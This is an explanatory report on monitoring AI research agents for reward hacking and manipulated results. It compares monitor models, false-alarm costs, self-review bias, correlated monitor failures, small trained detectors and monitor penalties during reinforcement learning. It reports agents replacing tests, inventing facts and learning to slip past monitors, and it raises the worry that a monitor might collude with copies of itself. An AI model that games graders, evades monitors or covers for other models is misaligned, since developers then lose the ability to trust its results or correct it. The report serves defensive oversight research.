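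A second training run will also rarely give exactly the same score. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of one point, as in the earlier best-of-20 example. The difference between two honest runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (√2), so the monitor must allow a gap of about 2.8 points to keep false alarms at 5%. The best of 20 runs beats a typical run by only 1.9 points on average, so a single re-run would expose the selection only about one time in five. Even a monitor that knew the method's true average would catch it only about 40% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. Counting the runs in the log takes less compute and is more reliable.

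Keeping detailed records also takes resources. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing a hash for most files and fuller evidence for selected claims. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If it is stored where the agent cannot change it, a later edit to the file will cause a mismatch. But a file that was false when the agent first saved it will still match its hash.

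## Choosing which model does the monitoring

Programs can count runs and recompute scores, but a person or a model has to judge whether a baseline was fair or an exclusion was reasonable. A developer can use a weaker trusted model for this, a frontier model (one of the most capable available), a model from a different vendor than the agent's, or a small model trained for the task. The best choice depends on the monitor's ability, trustworthiness and cost, and on whether it is likely to miss the same flaws as the agent.

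### What false alarms cost

A monitor with low running costs can still create a lot of work, because someone has to review the runs it flags. In the RH-Detect tests by Quan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the clean outputs at a threshold of 50, and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical 10,000 runs, of which 100 are manipulated and 9,900 are sound, and assumes each review takes half an hour.

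| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Sound runs flagged (needless reviews) | 218 | 3,495 |
| Manipulated runs flagged | about 89 | about 86 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 29% | 2% |
| Time spent on needless reviews | 109 hours | 1,748 hours |

The figures for manipulated runs are estimated from each model's overall accuracy, assuming about half of the test items were hacks. The two monitors would catch almost the same number of manipulated runs, but GPT-5 Nano would cause 16 times as many needless reviews.

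If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, the difference comes to about $164,000, or $16 per run. Gemini would therefore be the better buy at any price below $16 per run, even if GPT-5 Nano were free. Reading a trajectory usually costs far less. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.4 can judge a 10,000-token trajectory for about one cent, so a trajectory 100 times as long would cost about a dollar.

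With a higher threshold, GPT-5 Nano would raise fewer false alarms but miss more manipulated runs. Both monitors might do worse on real research projects. In the September version of Luo and colleagues' study, the auditor read the logs and code of whole projects and wrongly flagged about 30% of the clean ones.

### Ability and trust

The main argument for a frontier model is that it is more likely to understand a complicated experiment. Zhou and colleagues found that better problem solvers were generally better checkers too. A more able monitor may also be less sensitive to its instructions. In Kezendirane's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged between one and three of the 35 honest failures, whichever instructions and records it received. Llama 3.1 8B flagged anywhere from none to 20. (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is not a frontier model, but it was much better at the task than Llama.)

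Frontier models still differ in how well they monitor. Belenky and colleagues quote results from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of trajectories in which agents exploited flawed computer tasks. When the monitors saw the agents' commands but not their messages, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.95, Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.93 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.88. Given a trajectory with an exploit and one without, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked them in the wrong order more than twice as often as GPT-5.4 did, so a developer has to test the candidates instead of assuming that any frontier model will monitor well enough.

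The argument for a weaker trusted model is strongest when the agent might deliberately manipulate results, because a frontier monitor might share the agent's aims. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) describes a concern from earlier research that a model might recognize another copy's work and choose not to report it. The researchers did not observe such collusion, but ordinary tests could not rule it out, because a monitor that wanted to mislead its developers could perform well whenever it suspected a test.

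This concern matters less for honest errors and ordinary reward hacking, so the more capable monitor is usually the better choice. For deliberate manipulation, a developer could use both kinds of monitor and send a run to a person if either one flags it. A frontier monitor's flag is useful even if the monitor isn't trusted, because a person can check the evidence behind it, though an all-clear is much harder to check. The drawback of using both is having to deal with false alarms from each.

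The trusted monitor can be a program instead of a language model. Kezendirane wrote a deterministic check with two rules, one for each known kind of manipulation. It caught all 14 manipulated runs and flagged one honest failure, while Gemini caught between 6 and 11 depending on the instructions and records it was given. The rules could not catch a kind of manipulation that nobody had described, but Gemini also missed the unfamiliar kind in that experiment. Llama, a weak model, added little. In a second set of runs, which included 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes, it flagged the failures only slightly more often than the successes.

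### Self-review and shared errors

A model may be too lenient when it reviews its own work, even without any intention to mislead. Khullar and colleagues tested this with ten models by presenting the same action in different ways. In one condition, the monitor saw the action in a new conversation, as material from a user. In others, the action appeared as something the monitor had just done.

Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In a test on software fixes, the AUROC was 0.99 when the model judged its code in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model judged the code in its next reply, and to 0.89 when it wrote and judged it in a single reply. The model therefore ranked 8% to 11% of pairs in the wrong order, up from about 1%. In another test, monitors were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared to be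 their own.

The effect was strongest when the model had actually written the work, and giving it more time to reason did not consistently help. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' outputs may therefore overestimate how well it will review its own. However, telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias, which suggests that starting a new conversation for the review is a simple precaution.

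A copy of the agent has the same blind spots, even in a new conversation. If the agent hasn't learned that two scans of one patient must stay on the same side of a data split, a copy probably won't notice the mistake either. This is the main argument for using a monitor from another vendor, which will have been trained differently and may have learned different things.

Suppose two monitors each miss 30 of 100 manipulated runs. If their errors are independent, about nine runs will be missed by both. If the second monitor misses 60% of the runs that the first missed, 18 will be missed by both. Real models' errors are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) cites research showing that language models make the same mistakes far more often than independence would predict.

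Monitors can also fail together because they read the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* gives the example of three strong models judging an agent's proposal to pay an invoice. All three read the same e-mail, so a misleading e-mail could mislead them all. In research, a falsified log could likewise mislead monitors from three vendors, so giving one monitor access to the machine's own records may help more than adding a monitor from a fourth vendor.

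### What happened when Dong changed the auditor

CrossAudit, the system that Dong tested, will not run if the user names the same vendor for the model that writes the work and the model that audits it. To see what difference the auditor made, Dong replaced GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet came from the same vendor as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the code, and was the stronger of the two. Each auditor read the same short programs eight times.

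The usual rule counts only faults serious enough to block a program. Dong also tried a looser rule that counted any remark about a fault.

| Auditor | Rule for flagging | Defective programs flagged (of 110) | Correct programs flagged (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Blocking fault | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Blocking fault | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any fault | 34.5% | 19.3% |
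| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Any fault | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Under the usual rule, switching the auditor to Sonnet cut the number of defective programs caught from 33 to four, lowering the detection rate by 26.4 percentage points. But Sonnet also raised far fewer false alarms. Under the looser rule, Sonnet flagged more of both the defective and the correct programs than the other auditor did.

Sonnet had therefore commented on 65 of the defective programs but rated a fault as blocking in only four. The detection rate depended heavily on how serious Sonnet considered each fault, not just on whether it noticed one. Its comments may not have described the actual defects, so the 59.1% is not proof that it was the better auditor either. Under the looser rule, both models flagged defective programs about 1.7 to 1.8 times as often as correct ones.

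The two models also ran under different settings. CrossAudit ran Sonnet at temperature 0, so its eight readings were nearly identical, while Terra's varied. From one reading to eight, Sonnet's detection rate rose by 3.0 points and Terra's by 19.3, which widened the gap between them from 10.1 points to 26.4. Because the model, the vendor and the settings all changed together, the test can't show which caused the difference.

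A fair comparison would measure both auditors' detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. This isn't possible with Dong's data, because none of the four rules Dong tried gave Sonnet a false-alarm rate between 3.3% and 34.0%.

But in another of Dong's comparisons, GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model from the same vendor as Terra, caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective programs than Terra when each model had four readings (95% interval 2.9 to 21.3), with almost the same false-alarm rate. The result was exploratory, and Astra was also the independent reviewer of Dong's reports, so it was checking claims about itself.

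A developer who replaces one monitor with another can't keep the same rule for flagging. If a developer had put Sonnet into CrossAudit without adjusting the rule, Sonnet would have missed 106 of the 110 defective programs, however good it was at finding faults.

### Training a small model for the job

Belenky and colleagues at the company Tamarillo trained a detector with about 14 million parameters, tiny by the standards of modern language models. It turns a Terminal-Wrench trajectory into a list of 128 numbers, from which a simple statistical model estimates the chance of reward hacking. Training took 15 hours on a laptop.

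The detector had an AUROC of 0.947 on tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 0.951 for a frontier language model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 83% of the hacks and the frontier model caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues did not measure the detector's cost, but they estimate that it is about one ten-thousandth of the frontier model's per trajectory, with a range from one thousandth to one hundred-thousandth. At that price, a developer could check every run as it happened.

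However, the detector relied heavily on what the agents had written about their work. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text, its AUROC fell to 0.621. A version trained without the text reached an AUROC of 0.763 and caught 23% of the hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

The data may also have made the task too easy. The agents that cheated were told to, and another model then rewrote their messages to remove references to hacking but left the clean trajectories unchanged. The detector may therefore have learned to recognize the rewriting as well as the cheating, which would help explain why it did so badly without the text.

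A harder test is whether a trained monitor works on a new source of data. To test this, Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of the six RH-Detect data sets at a time and tested it on the remaining one. The table gives the AUROC on that remaining data set before training and after training, with the latter averaged over three training runs.

| Data set left out of training | Before training | After training | Change |
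|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien (code and literature questions) | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Matonski (prompts that invite hacking) | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the Jozdien data set. Across the other five, AUROC fell by about 0.005 on average, because the loss on School of Reward Hacks outweighed four small gains. The trained model also remained behind two inexpensive models without special training. Calculated the same way, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 0.951 and Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged 0.943.

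Training also made the model more confident in some of its mistakes, which is a problem for a developer who reviews the highest-scoring runs first. The training didn't transfer to a different format, either. After Quan and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking, its AUROC was 0.999 on new questions of that kind, but its AUROC on ordinary outputs fell from 0.783 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing.

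Quan and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The model earned more reward the closer its estimated probability of hacking was to the correct answer. Its AUROC rose by about 0.018 on School of Reward Hacks, which they had again left out of training. The gain was not statistically significant, but this method avoided the large loss.

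A small trained monitor is therefore best suited to work that resembles its training data, such as thousands of similar runs by one agent. A developer who starts a new kind of experiment or changes the agent would need to test the monitor again.

### Monitors during reinforcement learning

Developers can also use a monitor while training the agent. During reinforcement learning, an agent may learn to exploit a loophole in the grader, so the developer can subtract points whenever the monitor detects cheating. The monitor's mistakes then affect what the agent learns.

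Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B in three environments with loopholes. In the main one, it earned 3 points for passing the tests on a programming problem and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could also pass by replacing the tests. Suppose that a flag costs 3 points, the monitor is right 90% of the time, and the agent can solve 35% of the problems honestly. The average rewards are then:

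cheating: 3.5 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8

honest attempt: (0.35 × 3.5) + (0.65 × 0.5) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25.

Honest work yields more than cheating, which matches the figures Wong and colleagues give. But cheating yields more if the detection rate falls below 75% and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. At the 75% threshold, cheating yields 3.5 − (0.75 × 3) = 1.25.

Training can cause this fall in detection. A real monitor misses some kinds of cheating more often than others, and an agent earns more reward when it cheats in those ways, so training makes them more common. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes, which gave the agent no pattern to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented reward hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A test on existing outputs is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor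 will work during training.

Wong and colleagues compared four language models as monitors. All four were about equally accurate before the agent was trained, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. The agent solved 19.4% of the problems honestly after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% with the less capable Qwen3 235B. All four monitors were much larger than the 4-billion-parameter agent, so even a large advantage in ability didn't prevent the loss of accuracy.

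Switching to another vendor's monitor after training offered only limited protection. In three of the training runs with Qwen3 235B as the monitor, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three models from other vendors, not used in the training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same agent's work. The 95% intervals are wide, from about 12% to 51%, and stronger monitors or better instructions might have given better results. Still, a developer who trains against one monitor can't assume that a second one will provide an independent check.

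Monitors that read an agent's internal activity also lost accuracy. *HACKTRACE* (2026) proposes one that uses small classifiers to detect attempted shortcuts while the agent is still writing. It needs almost no extra computation because the classifiers read internal states that the agent has already computed. In the paper's tests, using the monitor as a penalty during training led to less cheating than the alternatives. It requires access to the agent's internal states, so developers can't use it on most agents that run on another company's servers.

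Wong and colleagues found that weak or infrequent penalties did little to stop reward hacking, while stronger ones stopped more of it but gave the agent more reason to learn to avoid detection. Reward hacking was also less common on easier problems, because the agent could earn more reward honestly. Without a monitor, the agent learned to cheat in every training run on the hardest problems and in 60% of runs on the easiest.

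In one of the other environments, the agent wrote short biographies and earned reward for including many facts, some of which it invented. An ordinary monitor made no difference, but combining a more capable monitor, a lower threshold and easier problems stopped the agent from learning to invent facts. The study trained only one small agent, so larger agents might respond differently.

Using a monitor in training can also damage the evidence that later monitors rely on. Wong and colleagues cite an OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalizing an agent for what it wrote in its chain of thought could make its reasoning less revealing without stopping the cheating. A developer who depends on the chain of thought to check finished experiments therefore has good reason to leave it out of the reward.

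### What AI companies do

Public information about the companies' own monitoring is limited, and much of it covers coding in general rather than research experiments. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* summarized an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI. OpenAI says a frontier reasoning model reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and returns results about 30 minutes later.

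So OpenAI has favoured ability over low cost, at least for this work. The monitor reads 99.9% of the traffic, but the article doesn't report how many problems it finds or misses.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic uses several layers of automated review and that people read about 30 summaries a week. At that pace, the 218 needless reviews in the earlier example would take about seven weeks, and the 3,495 would take more than two years. If people can read so few, the automated layers need a very low false-alarm rate or a reliable way to put the most serious cases first.

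Both companies review the coding sessions after they end, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use. A half-hour delay is less serious for a research result because the researcher can still withdraw it, though it matters more if other agents have already started experiments based on the result.

The capability gap can also widen suddenly when a company introduces a new agent. The monitor keeps judging the new agent by rules written for the old one until someone updates them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which appears to be the analysis Help Net Security summarized, warns that routine changes can also gradually make safeguards less accurate and less independent. For example, a company might drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The researchers worked from public descriptions of how the companies' systems should operate,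 so they could not see how often this happens.

According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.
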